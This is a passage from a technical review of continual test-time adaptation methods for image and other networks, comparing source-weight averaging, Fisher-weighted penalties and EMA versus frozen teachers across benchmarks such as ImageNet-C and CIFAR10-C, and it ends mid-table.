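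The results at both ends of the sweep match the derivation. A low α keeps the network close to its source weights, which give the ResNet-50 an error of 68.6% with recomputed batch statistics. As α approaches 1, the averaging disappears and the error approaches the 60.8% measured without averaging.

Raising α from 0.99 to 0.9975 alters λ fourfold but changes no network's error by more than 1.1 points, so a rough choice of α is good enough on this stream. The formula h/(h + λ) helps to explain why. A fourfold change in λ moves the resting point by at most a third of the distance to the minimum (from 67% to 33%, for example), and by much less in very steep or very flat directions. Too strong a pull raises error more than too weak a pull, since lowering α from 0.99 to 0.9 adds 7 to 8 points, while raising it to 0.99975 adds 1 to 4.

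The sweep is weak evidence for the exact formula, because almost any adjustable pull towards the source would have a best setting in the middle. It also provides little evidence about long deployments. The error rates suggest that the researchers used the short form of ImageNet-C, which has 1,172 batches. At α = 0.99975, that is less than half a half-life, so neither the weak pull nor the errors it is meant to limit had much time to build up.

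### Scaling α with the learning rate and batch size

The strength of the pull toward the source weights depends on both α and the learning rate η. Because λ = (1 − α)/(αη), a tenfold increase in η at a fixed α makes the pull ten times weaker relative to the loss. When Marsden and colleagues added source averaging to TENT to test generalisation across corruptions, they set the averaging term to five times the learning rate instead of using α = 0.99. If that term is 1 − α, the equivalent λ without momentum is about 5 at both of the learning rates they compared.

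The network averages once per update, so the number of images over which a displacement from the source weights halves depends on the batch size. With α = 0.99, that number is about 4,400 for batches of 64 and 69 for single images.

Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023), in *How to Scale Your EMA*, derived a correction for this in a related case, an exponential moving average that follows a network during training. When the batch size is multiplied by κ, their rule multiplies the learning rate by κ and changes the average's momentum from ρ to ρ^κ. They proved that this preserves the course of training in the limit of small learning rates. In a noisy problem with one parameter, runs that used the rule followed the original course with batches 8 and 256 times as large, while runs that kept the old momentum did not.

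The informal argument behind the rule also applies to source averaging. If the gradient barely changes over κ small batches, the κ updates multiply the old displacement by α^κ and add roughly κ gradient steps. A single update with α^κ and κη in place of α and η has nearly the same effect. For batches of 16 instead of 64, κ is ¼, so α should rise from 0.99 to about 0.9975 and η should fall to about 0.00006, which leaves λ almost unchanged. These values are calculated rather than found by experiment.

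Rescaling cannot repair the unreliable batch statistics that small batches produce. Networks with layer normalisation do not use batch statistics, so they can process images one at a time, add up the gradients, and update and average the weights only after every 64 images, with η and α unchanged. Marsden and colleagues tried this with ROID and a ViT-b-16 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The error was 44.1%, compared with 44.2% for full batches, and peak memory fell from 10.9 to 0.69 gigabytes.

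### Choosing α without labels

Choosing α from the sweep requires labels to compare errors, and a deployed network has none. The same problem affects every setting in test-time adaptation. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) ran seven methods (not including ROID) on five datasets, selecting learning rates and other settings by several criteria that need no test labels. No criterion consistently matched selection with the test labels.

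Low entropy was the worst criterion for choosing settings. On CIFAR100-C, it selected settings that gave TENT an accuracy of 5.3%, while the best available settings gave 60.2% and the unadapted network 53.6%. It would also be a poor guide to α, because a weaker pull towards the source weights leaves the network freer to lower its entropy. Choosing α by low entropy would therefore tend to give a value close to 1, whether or not the predictions were right.

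Accuracy on labelled source images worked much better for TENT on this dataset, at 59.9%. For α, however, it probably has the opposite bias, because a stronger pull keeps the network closer to the source weights, which already suit those images. Using it also requires source data.

Only MEMO, which adapts to each image separately and then returns to the source weights, was robust to the choice of settings. Its accuracy on CIFAR100-C stayed between 59.3% and 61.3% under every criterion. This full reset is the extreme case of source averaging, with α = 0. It makes bad settings almost harmless, but the network can't use what it learns from one image on the next, and MEMO needs far more computation per image.

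Marsden and colleagues took the other common approach and used one value of α for all their benchmarks. This worked, but settings do not always transfer. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports results for learning rates that were chosen with labels on the long form of ImageNet-C and then applied to other datasets. Two methods did better than with their default rates, but CoTTA did worse. Since λ depends on the learning rate, an α that suits one rate may not suit another.

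A few labels help considerably. With labels for 100 randomly chosen test images, Cygert and colleagues selected settings that gave TENT 59.2% on CIFAR100-C, one point below the best available. Across all their tests, only strategies that used some labels or source data worked consistently well.

Better label-free criteria may not close the gap completely. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show that unlabelled data can be insufficient even for a perfect selector. If two streams look the same by some measure but need different treatment, no rule based on that measure can be right about both. They found such cases on CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126 only by rearranging the stream, which left summary statistics that ignore order unchanged.

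The benefit of source averaging depends on the order of the images. When Marsden and colleagues added it to ROID's weighted loss on CIFAR100-C, the error fell from 31.1% to 29.5% if the corruptions came one after another, but rose from 35.2% to 35.4% if they were shuffled together. Both streams contained the same images, so no one could have told from a statistic computed on the pooled images which stream needed the averaging.

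## What did averaging with the source improve in experiments?

Most published comparisons are between complete methods that differ in their losses, the images they learn from and the weights they update, so they provide little evidence about the effect of averaging itself. Marsden and colleagues also ran tests that changed only the source averaging. A few later papers on speech, object detection and laser scans did the same for related forms of averaging.

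### Training on one corruption, testing on the rest

In the test for loss of generalisation, Marsden and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to a single ImageNet-C corruption at a lower or a higher learning rate. They used severity three and measured the error on clean images and all 15 corruptions. They ran the test with and without averaging for three kinds of training: TENT, TENT with ROID's weighting of images, and ordinary training on correct labels.

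The table covers the last two. Each figure is the error at the higher learning rate minus the error at the lower one, in percentage points, so a negative figure means stronger adaptation helped. The first two columns of figures are averages over the 15 training corruptions. The last column gives the largest increase on any corruption the network had not trained on.

| Training | Same corruption | Clean images | Worst other corruption |
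|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | −4.8 | +1.4 | +4.4 |
| Correct labels, with averaging | −2.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Weighted TENT | −3.9 | +2.6 | +5.9 |
| Weighted TENT, with averaging | −2.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 |

The pattern is clearest on glass blur. With weighted TENT, the higher rate lowered the error by 7.9 points on glass blur but raised it by 5.9 points on fog and 5.0 on clean images. With averaging, the higher rate lowered the error on glass blur by 5.3 points and raised it by only 1.1 on fog and 1.0 on clean images.

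Training on correct labels hurt performance on clean images about half as much as weighted TENT did, so training on narrow data can hurt performance considerably even without wrong pseudo-labels.

Averaging removed between a third and a half of the extra gain on the training corruption, but it also removed about three quarters or more of the harm to clean images. This is a good trade if conditions are going to change. One likely reason is that the source weights lie near a minimum of the loss for clean images, where the harm grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the distance removes about three quarters of the harm.

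Any other way of keeping the network close to its source, such as a lower learning rate or a shorter run, might make use of the same effect. Marsden and colleagues did not compare averaging with these alternatives when both gave the same gain on the training corruption. In the CLIP experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, such alternatives did worse than mixing the weights, but those networks were trained on labelled data. The figures also compare two learning rates rather than a network before and after adaptation, so they would not show any damage that the lower rate had already done.

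### Forgetting, and EATA's alternative

The test for catastrophic forgetting used the long form of ImageNet-C and alternated corrupted and clean images, with the networks adapting on both. CoTTA's error on clean images rose, while EATA largely avoided such a rise and ROID did slightly better, with an error close to that of the unadapted source network.

EATA also pulls the network towards its source weights, but it pulls harder on some weights than on others. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, add this penalty to the entropy loss:

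β Σᵢ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

Here θᵢ is one of the adapting weights, θ₀,ᵢ is its source value, β sets the overall strength, and ωᵢ is the weight's importance. To estimate the importance, the source network first labels a set of Q unlabelled images that resemble its training data. The method then computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss ℓ on these pseudo-labels, squares it for each weight and averages over the images:

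ωᵢ = (1/Q) Σ_q (∂ℓ_q/∂θᵢ)².

This is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in each weight alters the network's predictions. The calculation happens once, before adaptation starts. *Elastic weight consolidation*, an earlier method for learning tasks in sequence, uses the same kind of penalty but normally needs labelled training data.

Under plain gradient descent, source averaging is equivalent to a penalty of strength λ on every weight. EATA's penalty gives each weight its own strength, 2βωᵢ. A weight with little influence on clean photographs can therefore move almost freely under EATA, while source averaging pulls it back as hard as any other. This should let EATA adapt further for the same amount of forgetting. But EATA estimates the importance ωᵢ only from source-like images, so a weight that matters for fog but not for clear weather gets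 little protection while the network adapts to noise.

Niu and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 through the ImageNet-C corruptions without restarts. TENT's accuracy fell rapidly after the first three corruptions, on both corrupted and clean images, and eventually reached zero. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level. When the model was restarted before each corruption, EATA's penalty raised the mean error on corrupted images only slightly, from 51.9% to 52.2%.

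Marsden and colleagues consider it an advantage that ROID needs only the source weights, while EATA needs source data. EATA doesn't need much, though. Niu and colleagues found that results were stable with 300 or more unlabelled images, and they propose selecting these from the stream by using a detector to filter out unfamiliar data. Their main experiments used 2,000 images. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), which extends EATA, keeps its penalty.

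The forgetting test provides limited evidence for averaging because it compares three complete methods and doesn't include a run of ROID without averaging. CoTTA updates every weight, while EATA and ROID update only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, and this alone could explain much of the difference in forgetting.

The clean stretches, each 782 batches long, also give ROID time to recover. Source averaging halves any earlier displacement of the weights every 69 batches. If nothing else moved the weights, the displacement left by the last corruption would average only 13% of its initial size over the clean stretch. The test shows that ROID returns quickly to its original performance, but it is weaker evidence of how ROID performs on the first few clean images after a long spell of fog, which might matter more for a car leaving a fog bank.

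### Narrow and broad streams

The most direct evidence is an ablation in which Marsden and colleagues added ROID's components one at a time and measured the error after each. They added source averaging third, after the soft likelihood ratio loss and the weighting of images.

The experiments used four kinds of stream. Sequential streams present one domain after another, with the classes in random order. Correlated streams also present one domain after another, but with the images sorted by class. Mixed streams shuffle all the domains together, and mixed correlated streams shuffle the domains but keep runs of the same class. The datasets included ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-D109, which contains clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs and sketches in 109 classes.

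The table gives the error in per cent before and after the addition of averaging. All results are means of five runs.

| Dataset | Sequential | Mixed | Correlated | Mixed correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 17.7 → 17.7 | 26.9 → 29.1 | 29.1 → 28.1 | 41.9 → 31.0 |
| CIFAR100-C | 31.1 → 29.5 | 35.2 → 35.4 | – | – |
| ImageNet-C | 60.8 → 56.2 | 72.1 → 71.4 | 91.6 → 44.7 | 88.9 → 53.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.1 → 52.3 | – | 50.4 → 49.8 | – |
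| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.1 → 65.5 | – | 63.1 → 61.7 | – |
| ImageNet-D109 | 52.0 → 48.9 | 51.6 → 51.5 | 67.6 → 49.2 | 52.6 → 49.8 |
| Mean | 46.1 → 45.0 | 46.4 → 46.9 | 60.4 → 46.7 | 61.1 → 44.9 |

The four means are not directly comparable, because they cover different datasets and networks. The sequential and mixed tests used networks with batch normalisation, including a ResNet-50 for all the ImageNet variants. The correlated tests avoided batch normalisation, because class-correlated batches ruin its statistics. They used a ViT-b-16 for the ImageNet variants and a ResNet-26 with group normalisation for CIFAR10-C.

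Sequential and mixed streams can be compared fairly on the four datasets that appear in both columns, where the networks are also the same. On these datasets, averaging lowered the mean error by 2.3 points when the domains came in sequence and raised it by 0.4 points when they were mixed. The contrast is smaller in the published means because the sequential mean also includes ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where averaging raised the error.

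Source averaging removes the same fraction of the network's displacement from its source on every stream, so its value depends on which changes make up that displacement. During a stretch of fog, successive gradients reinforce changes that suit fog, including some that make the network worse on everything else, which matters once the fog ends. If every batch contains all 15 corruptions, changes that suit only one of them tend to cancel out. The changes that accumulate are useful for most of the images still to come, and source averaging partly undoes them.

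The same reasoning explains why averaging raised the error by 1.2 points on ImageNet-R and 1.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Each is a single domain, so conditions never change on the sequential stream, and protecting against a change has drawbacks but no benefit. Averaging is therefore worthwhile on a narrow stretch of data only if the stretch ends or the adaptation is going wrong.

Averaging lowered the mean error on the correlated streams by 13.7 points, but 96% of that improvement came from two datasets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D109. On ImageNet-C, the adapted network had collapsed before averaging, with an error of 91.6% compared with 60.2% for the unadapted network. Averaging reduced the error to 44.7%. On ImageNet-D109, the adapted network was also worse than the unadapted one (53.6%) before averaging and better after it. On the other three datasets, averaging lowered the error by only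 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Such a network can fail abruptly, as TENT did on the correlated ImageNet-C stream. Its error stayed between 52% and 59% on the first six corruptions, rose to 74% on the seventh and exceeded 99% on all the others. When images arrive sorted by class, each batch pushes the network towards predicting whatever class that batch contains. Marsden and colleagues describe averaging as a corrective measure in this setting, since it keeps undoing part of each bad update.

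Class order affects the benefit of averaging more than the mixing of domains does. On the correlated streams with the corruptions shuffled together, averaging still lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 35 points. The type of network does not explain this gain, because in the sweep of α, where the classes came in random order, the same ViT-b-16 did only about one point better at α = 0.99 than with almost no averaging. Stream length may explain part of the difference, however, because the correlated test appears to have used the long form of ImageNet-C and the sweep the short one.

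### How much of ROID's gain comes from averaging?

On the sequential streams, the complete method lowered the mean error from the source network's 61.7% to 43.9%. Averaging contributed 1.1 of those 17.8 points, or about 6%. Weighting the images contributed 6.5 points, and the consistency loss another 1.1.

This share depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. They added averaging after weighting, which had already removed most of the danger. In a separate test with randomly ordered classes, weighting alone kept TENT's predictions spread over the classes in almost every setting, including at learning rates well above the default. Averaging might contribute far more to a method without such a safeguard. The ablation has no run that uses averaging without weighting, and none that removes averaging from the finished method.

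On the correlated streams, the source network had a mean error of 54.6%. Adapting with the loss alone raised it to 80.0%, weighting then lowered it to 60.4%, and averaging lowered it further to 46.7%. Without averaging, adaptation was therefore worse on average than leaving the source network unchanged. Most of the remaining improvement, to 26.8%, came from the prior correction, which does not change the weights. Anyone comparing complete methods on such streams could therefore mistake the prior correction's gain for an effect of weight averaging.

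### Speech, object detection and laser scans

Two papers on removing noise from speech are useful to compare because they adapt the same source network to the same recordings with different losses. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Domain Invariant Embedding Transformation* introduced LaDen, which estimates how a separate speech-recognition encoder would represent a clean recording and trains the network to match that representation. *Test-Time Adaptation For Speech Enhancement Via Mask Polarization* (2026) introduced MPol, which sharpens the network's separation of speech from noise.

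Both papers report PESQ, a score for perceived quality, and SI-SDR, the ratio of speech to remaining distortion, measured in decibels. Higher is better for both. The table gives PESQ first and SI-SDR second.

| Method and recordings | Source network | Adapted, no averaging | Adapted, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaDen, new noise | 1.97 / 5.1 | 1.89 / 5.1 | 2.03 / 6.6 |
| LaDen, new speakers and noise | 2.42 / 11.5 | 2.54 / 13.1 | 2.59 / 12.0 |
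| MPol, new speakers and noise | 2.42 / 11.5 | 2.30 / 10.8 | 2.49 / 11.7 |

On the recordings with new speakers, MPol without averaging made the network worse by both measures, while MPol with averaging improved it slightly. LaDen without averaging raised SI-SDR by 1.6 decibels. Adding averaging removed about two thirds of that gain but slightly improved PESQ. As with the image streams, averaging helped most clearly where the updates alone made the network worse.

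In LaDen's test on new noise, averaging mostly undid harm caused by one of the method's own additions. With its main loss alone, LaDen scored 2.04 and 7.0. Adding a second loss term, which keeps the loudness of the output matched to the speech, made both scores worse, probably because these recordings contain many silences. Averaging then brought both scores almost back to their earlier values. On this dataset, leaving out both the second term and the averaging would have worked at least as well.

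*DESA-TTA* (2026) tested a fixed pull towards the source weights in an object detector that already learned from an EMA teacher, a second network whose weights are a running average of the detector's. The fixed pull improved detection, but varying both the strength of the pull and the speed of the running average gave the best results.

*APCoTTA* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied a random form of source averaging to a network that labels points in airborne laser scans as roofs, trees, cars and so on. At each step, the method randomly picks 1% of the weights in the layers it is training and mixes them with their source values, using a source share of 0.999, which resets them almost completely. On average, this shrinks the displacement in those layers by about 1% per step, the same rate as in ROID, but each weight moves back in rare jumps instead of small steps.

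The researchers tested the method on two sets of scans, one of a town and one of a village, with seven corruptions in sequence. The full method raised mean intersection over union (higher is better) from 40.8% to 49.7% on the town and from 32.4% to 46.2% on the village. Averaging with the source, which they added last, accounted for 0.9 and 0.6 points, or about 10% and 5% of the total gain.

Choosing which layers to train mattered far more than the mixing. When the network trained all its layers, with neither the mixing nor the filter for uncertain predictions, it scored 25.8% on the town, well below the unadapted network. Training only selected layers raised this to 47.5%. When Gao and colleagues strengthened the mixing by picking 10% of the weights at each step instead of 1%, the score fell by 3.4 points on the town and 3.1 on the village, several times the gain from mixing at its best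 setting.

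## Does averaging a network with its own past prevent collapse?

Source averaging mixes in weights that never change. A more common design averages the network's own weights over time and trains the network (the student) on the predictions of the averaged network (the teacher). *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 representative methods, and about a third use a teacher, usually of this kind.

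### From Mean Teacher to CoTTA

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, designed the scheme for training on many images of which only a few have labels. The student lowers two losses at once. A classification loss compares its predictions with the labels, where there are any. A consistency loss compares its predictions on all images with the teacher's, and the two networks receive differently altered copies of each image. After every gradient step, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

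θ′ ← βθ′ + (1 − β)θ.

The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the network's weights, with momentum β. On photographs of house numbers, 250 of them labelled, this method had an error of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% when the network served as its own teacher and 27.77% when it trained on the labels alone.

Tarvainen and Valpola describe a "virtuous feedback cycle" in which the teacher and student improve each other. They also warn that the teacher's targets may be wrong, and that relying on them too heavily stops the network from learning anything new. In their method the classification loss counteracts this, but a deployed network has no labels to compute that loss.

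Their choice of β also depends on having labels. They used 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later, because the student's early weights are inaccurate and the teacher should forget them quickly. In test-time adaptation, the oldest weights were trained on correct labels and all later ones on pseudo-labels, so forgetting the old weights is no longer clearly an advantage.

CoTTA, the method of Wang, Fink and colleagues, brought the EMA teacher to test-time adaptation. Both networks start from the source weights, and each batch goes through four steps:

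1. The teacher predicts the classes. If the source network's confidence in an image is low, CoTTA uses the teacher's mean prediction over 32 randomly altered copies of the image instead.
2. The student takes one gradient step to bring its predictions closer to these targets. The step can change every weight.
3. The teacher moves towards the student, with β = 0.999.
4. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with a small probability p, which was 0.01 in the original experiments.

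The teacher's predictions are the output.

On CIFAR10-C, TENT had an error of 20.7%. An EMA teacher reduced it to 18.3%, then averaging over altered copies reduced it to 17.4% and random restoration to 16.2%. The switch from TENT to an EMA teacher probably also changed which parameters were trained, since TENT trains only the scales and shifts. Without restoration, the network still deteriorated along the stream. On the twelfth corruption, contrast, its error was 13.6%, compared with 12.6% for recomputed statistics alone and 10.6% with restoration. Wang, Fink and colleagues concluded that errors can accumulate even when the pseudo-labels are more accurate.

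### Restoring weights at random

Random restoration, like APCoTTA's random mixing, has the same average effect as source averaging. If a weight differs from its source value by d, restoration resets it to that value with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected difference is then (1 − p)d, the same as source averaging gives with α = 1 − p. CoTTA's p of 0.01 therefore has the same average pull toward the source as ROID's α of 0.99.

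The two methods match only on average. For the whole network, the average move covers 1% of the distance to the source weights, but the random part has a typical length of √(p(1 − p)), or about 10%, of that distance. The random part also takes the student off the straight line between its current weights and the source weights, so the evidence for linear mode connectivity does not apply to the resulting network.

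Sójka, Masana and colleagues varied p in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). They ran CoTTA 20 times through each of four benchmarks and measured its average accuracy in per cent:

| Restoration probability p | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.5 |
| 0.001 | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| 0.01 | 53.7 | 24.8 | 35.6 | 13.7 |
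| 0.1 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 26.9 |
| Source network | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 |

No restoration probability for CoTTA worked well on all four benchmarks, and 0.01 was the worst on three of them. The other experiments used 0.001. The randomness of the restoration may explain the poor results, but the table does not test source averaging itself, because CoTTA trains many more weights than ROID.

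### An EMA teacher delays updates

Applying the teacher's update n times gives

θ′ₙ = βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱθᵢ,

where θᵢ is the student after batch i, and i runs from 1 to n. The source weights θ₀ have an explicit share of βⁿ. One pass through the short form of ImageNet-C takes 1,172 batches. With β = 0.999, the source share is 31% after one pass, 3% after three and practically zero after 20. With β = 0.9999, it is still 10% after 20 passes, but less than 0.001% after 100.

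This share understates the influence of the source, because the student also started from the source weights. After batch i, the student's weights are θ₀ plus all the changes so far, u₁ + … + uᵢ. Substituting this into the formula gives

θ′ₙ = θ₀ + Σⱼ (1 − βⁿ⁻ʲ⁺¹)uⱼ.

An EMA teacher only delays a harmful change. With β = 0.999, it has absorbed half of the change after 693 batches, 69% after one pass and 97% after three. Source averaging removes the change over time; with α = 0.99, the change shrinks towards zero, halving every 69 batches. CoTTA relies on random restoration for this removal.

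An EMA teacher can average out most of the random error in the student's updates, but not a persistent bias. If the student drifts steadily in one direction, the teacher follows β/(1 − β) batches behind. For β = 0.999, that is 999 batches, less than one pass through ImageNet-C. If the student's weights instead varied independently from batch to batch around a fixed point, the teacher's weights would vary only about 2% as much with the same β.

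The delay does not break the feedback loop that makes errors accumulate. Sójka and colleagues split each student update into the step that correct labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. The teacher averages these errors into its weights, so its pseudo-labels get worse and the next errors are larger. Like entropy, the consistency loss is zero once both networks assign every image to a single class with full confidence.

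However, the formula does not prove that the network will collapse. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran CoTTA through the same ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow that made TENT decline, updating it after each of 16,000 street scenes. The source weights' explicit share of the average was negligible by the end, but mean intersection over union was 70.9% in the first round of fog and 70.8% in the last. Whether the student drifts depends on the loss, the learning rate and the data.

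### Freezing the teacher

Sójka and colleagues test the feedback loop directly by setting β to 1, which keeps the teacher at the source weights. They call this an intransigent teacher. It involves no averaging, so comparing it with an EMA teacher isolates the effect of the moving average. The frozen teacher can still recompute its batch statistics, and the student can learn something new because the two networks receive different versions of each image.

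The first experiment used a ResNet-50 with a single loss and no restoration or other safeguards. The loss was either CoTTA's consistency loss or AdaContrast's contrastive loss, which makes the network's internal features similar for two altered copies of the same image and different for different images. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent. The row for recomputed statistics comes from the main experiments in the same paper.

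| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, 1 pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Consistency, EMA teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, EMA teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

After one pass, the EMA and frozen teachers looked almost equally good. With the EMA teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second pass for the consistency loss and after the third for the contrastive loss. The frozen teacher prevented this decline with both losses. However, weight updates with the consistency loss left the student no better than a network that only recomputes its statistics, while with the contrastive loss they added about five points.

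The main experiments used four complete methods: AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA (which learns from a stored, class-balanced set of recent images) and PETAL (a relative of CoTTA with an added penalty). Each method ran on five long streams with batch sizes of 10 and 64, giving 40 cases. Accuracy was at least one point below the source network's in 21 cases with EMA teachers and in three with frozen teachers, all three with batches of 10. Freezing the teacher raised accuracy in 30 cases and lowered it in ten.

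These are the accuracies for batches of 64, with the EMA teacher first and the frozen teacher second. The first four streams repeat a benchmark 20 times, while CCC runs once.

| Method | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 → 85.4 | 18.8 → 40.4 | 26.5 → 38.1 | 61.7 → 64.4 | 2.4 → 23.6 |
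| CoTTA | 56.0 → 68.3 | 52.8 → 35.4 | 50.5 → 39.5 | 45.6 → 56.0 | 8.3 → 26.3 |
| RoTTA | 82.3 → 79.7 | 13.2 → 32.9 | 43.4 → 39.7 | 50.3 → 56.6 | 1.1 → 21.7 |
| PETAL | 56.3 → 78.8 | 36.8 → 32.3 | 40.7 → 39.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 13.1 → 16.3 |

On CCC, all four methods collapsed with an EMA teacher. Freezing the teacher helped all four, but none reached the 27.3% achieved with recomputed statistics. Averaged over the five streams, only AdaContrast with a frozen teacher (50.4%) clearly beat recomputed statistics (46.4%). It also beat PeTTA (46.6%), a method by Hoang and colleagues that adjusts the teacher's momentum as it runs.

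CoTTA and PETAL were run with one altered copy of each image, instead of 32, to save time. In a separate check on CIFAR10-C, 32 copies gave higher accuracy, but both methods still collapsed.

Batch normalisation does not explain the collapses. The researchers also tested three networks without it (a ViT, a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt) on 20 passes through ImageNet-C, using the learning rates that had worked best for the original methods on a single pass. With an EMA teacher, all 12 combinations of network and method scored below the source network, whereas with a frozen teacher, eight scored above it, mostly by small margins. Collapse also occurs in language models. *CTTA-T* (2025) tested methods for adapting them on long sequences of text-understanding tasks, and every existing method it tested collapsed, including CoTTA.

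### Negative flips and effective rank

Sójka and colleagues used two further measurements to look for damage that average accuracy can hide. One was the negative flip rate, the share of all images that the source network classifies correctly and the adapted network gets wrong. It stayed level on every benchmark with frozen teachers, but rose in most experiments with EMA teachers. For CoTTA it rose with each repetition even where average accuracy was high, so the researchers suspected that a long enough stream would cause a collapse.

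The negative flip rate counts only the correct answers a network loses, and a network can gain more than it loses. The rate also cannot exceed the source network's accuracy, which is 18% on ImageNet-C, so a low rate there may just mean that the source network had few correct answers to lose.

The effective rank measures the variety of the network's internal features. Every 50 batches, the researchers extracted the student's features for the same 150 images, arranged them in a matrix and computed its singular values σᵢ, which measure how much the features vary in different directions. With pᵢ as each singular value's share of their sum,

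effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The effective rank of the features is 1 if they all lie along one direction, and 150 if they spread equally over 150 directions. With batches of 64, six of the 16 runs on the four repeated benchmarks ended below the source network's accuracy. The effective rank dropped sharply in four of those six, for example by half, and declined slightly in the other two. It remained high with frozen teachers.

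Unlike the negative flip rate, the effective rank needs no labels. But the 150 images came from all the domains in the stream, and a deployed network would not have images of conditions it hasn't encountered yet. The results also show that lower rank and collapse occur together, but not that either causes the other.

### When the EMA teacher does better

Freezing the teacher reduced CoTTA's accuracy by 17.4 points on the long ImageNet-C stream and by 11.0 points on ImageNet-R. CoTTA with its EMA teacher was the best method tested on both streams. A frozen teacher with recomputed statistics correctly classifies only 31% of ImageNet-C images, however much the student improves, while an EMA teacher can improve with the student. Sójka and colleagues accept that the frozen teacher is too restrictive here, which is a problem of adaptability rather than stability.

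CoTTA also did better on short streams with the EMA teacher than with a frozen one. After a single pass, the EMA version was more accurate on all four benchmarks, by 4.5 to 13.6 points. The largest gap was on CIFAR10-C, where it reached 82.2% and the frozen version 68.6%. Over 20 passes, however, the EMA version averaged 56.0% and the frozen one 68.3%. A comparison on the standard benchmark would therefore have favoured the EMA version, even though it later collapsed.

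A compromise is to let the teacher update during the first pass and then freeze it. Over 20 passes, this gave CoTTA 45.0% on ImageNet-C, about midway between the frozen and EMA versions, and 72.0% on CIFAR10-C, better than either. On DomainNet-126, however, it gave 49.1%, below the source network's 54.7%. Freezing the teacher late can make permanent any errors it has already learned, and without labels it is hard to know when to freeze it.

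### How long is long enough?

A slower EMA teacher can look better than a frozen one if the test ends early enough. The table gives average accuracy over 20 passes for different values of β, and the teacher's delay behind a steadily drifting student.

| β | Delay in batches | AdaContrast, CIFAR10-C | CoTTA, CIFAR10-C | AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | CoTTA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 79.0 | 10.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
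| 0.99 | 99 | 79.3 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 23.6 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 81.9 | 55.9 | 18.8 | 52.8 |
| 0.9995 | 1,999 | 83.2 | 68.6 | 25.6 | 55.1 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 85.8 | 78.3 | 38.6 | 50.9 |
| 1 (frozen) | – | 85.4 | 68.4 | 40.4 | 35.4 |

In three of the four columns, the best EMA teacher beat the frozen one. But when the CoTTA test was extended from 20 passes to 100, accuracy with β = 0.9999 eventually fell below that of the frozen teacher. The paper lists the benchmark for this test as CIFAR10-C in its appendix but as ImageNet-C in its main text. On either benchmark, the source model's explicit share of the averaged weights is practically zero after 100 passes.

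Many tests are far too short to reveal such a decline. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in TENT, EATA or recomputed statistics over 256 batches of CIFAR10-C. None of these methods has an EMA teacher, but in one with β = 0.999, the source model's parameters would still have a coefficient of 0.77 in the average at the end of such a test.

Repeated passes also give different results from a stream of new images. In *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026) reported that CoTTA's error rose from 62.7% on the short form of ImageNet-C to 69.7% on the long form. On the brightness corruption it rose from 36.6% to 62.2%, well above the source network's 41.1%. The long form contains as many images as ten passes through the short form. CoTTA's overall accuracy on it was therefore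 30.3%, compared with the average of 52.8% that Sójka and colleagues measured over 20 repeated passes.

Seeing the same images again may therefore have helped CoTTA in the repeated test. But each domain also lasts ten times as long in the long form, and the two groups may have used different settings. Repetition alone does not prevent decline, since CoTTA also declined on the repeated versions of CIFAR10-C and DomainNet-126. Still, CoTTA's strongest results with an EMA teacher come from repeated images, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform in a deployment where most images are new.

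### How much depends on tuning?

Sójka and colleagues also compared the teachers after using the test labels to choose a learning rate separately for each benchmark, which shows the best each design can achieve. They included versions with no teacher, in which the student learns from its own predictions. The table gives average accuracy over the four repeated benchmarks, on which the source network averages 41.4%.

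| Method | No teacher, best rate | EMA, default rate | EMA, best rate | Frozen, default rate | Frozen, best rate |
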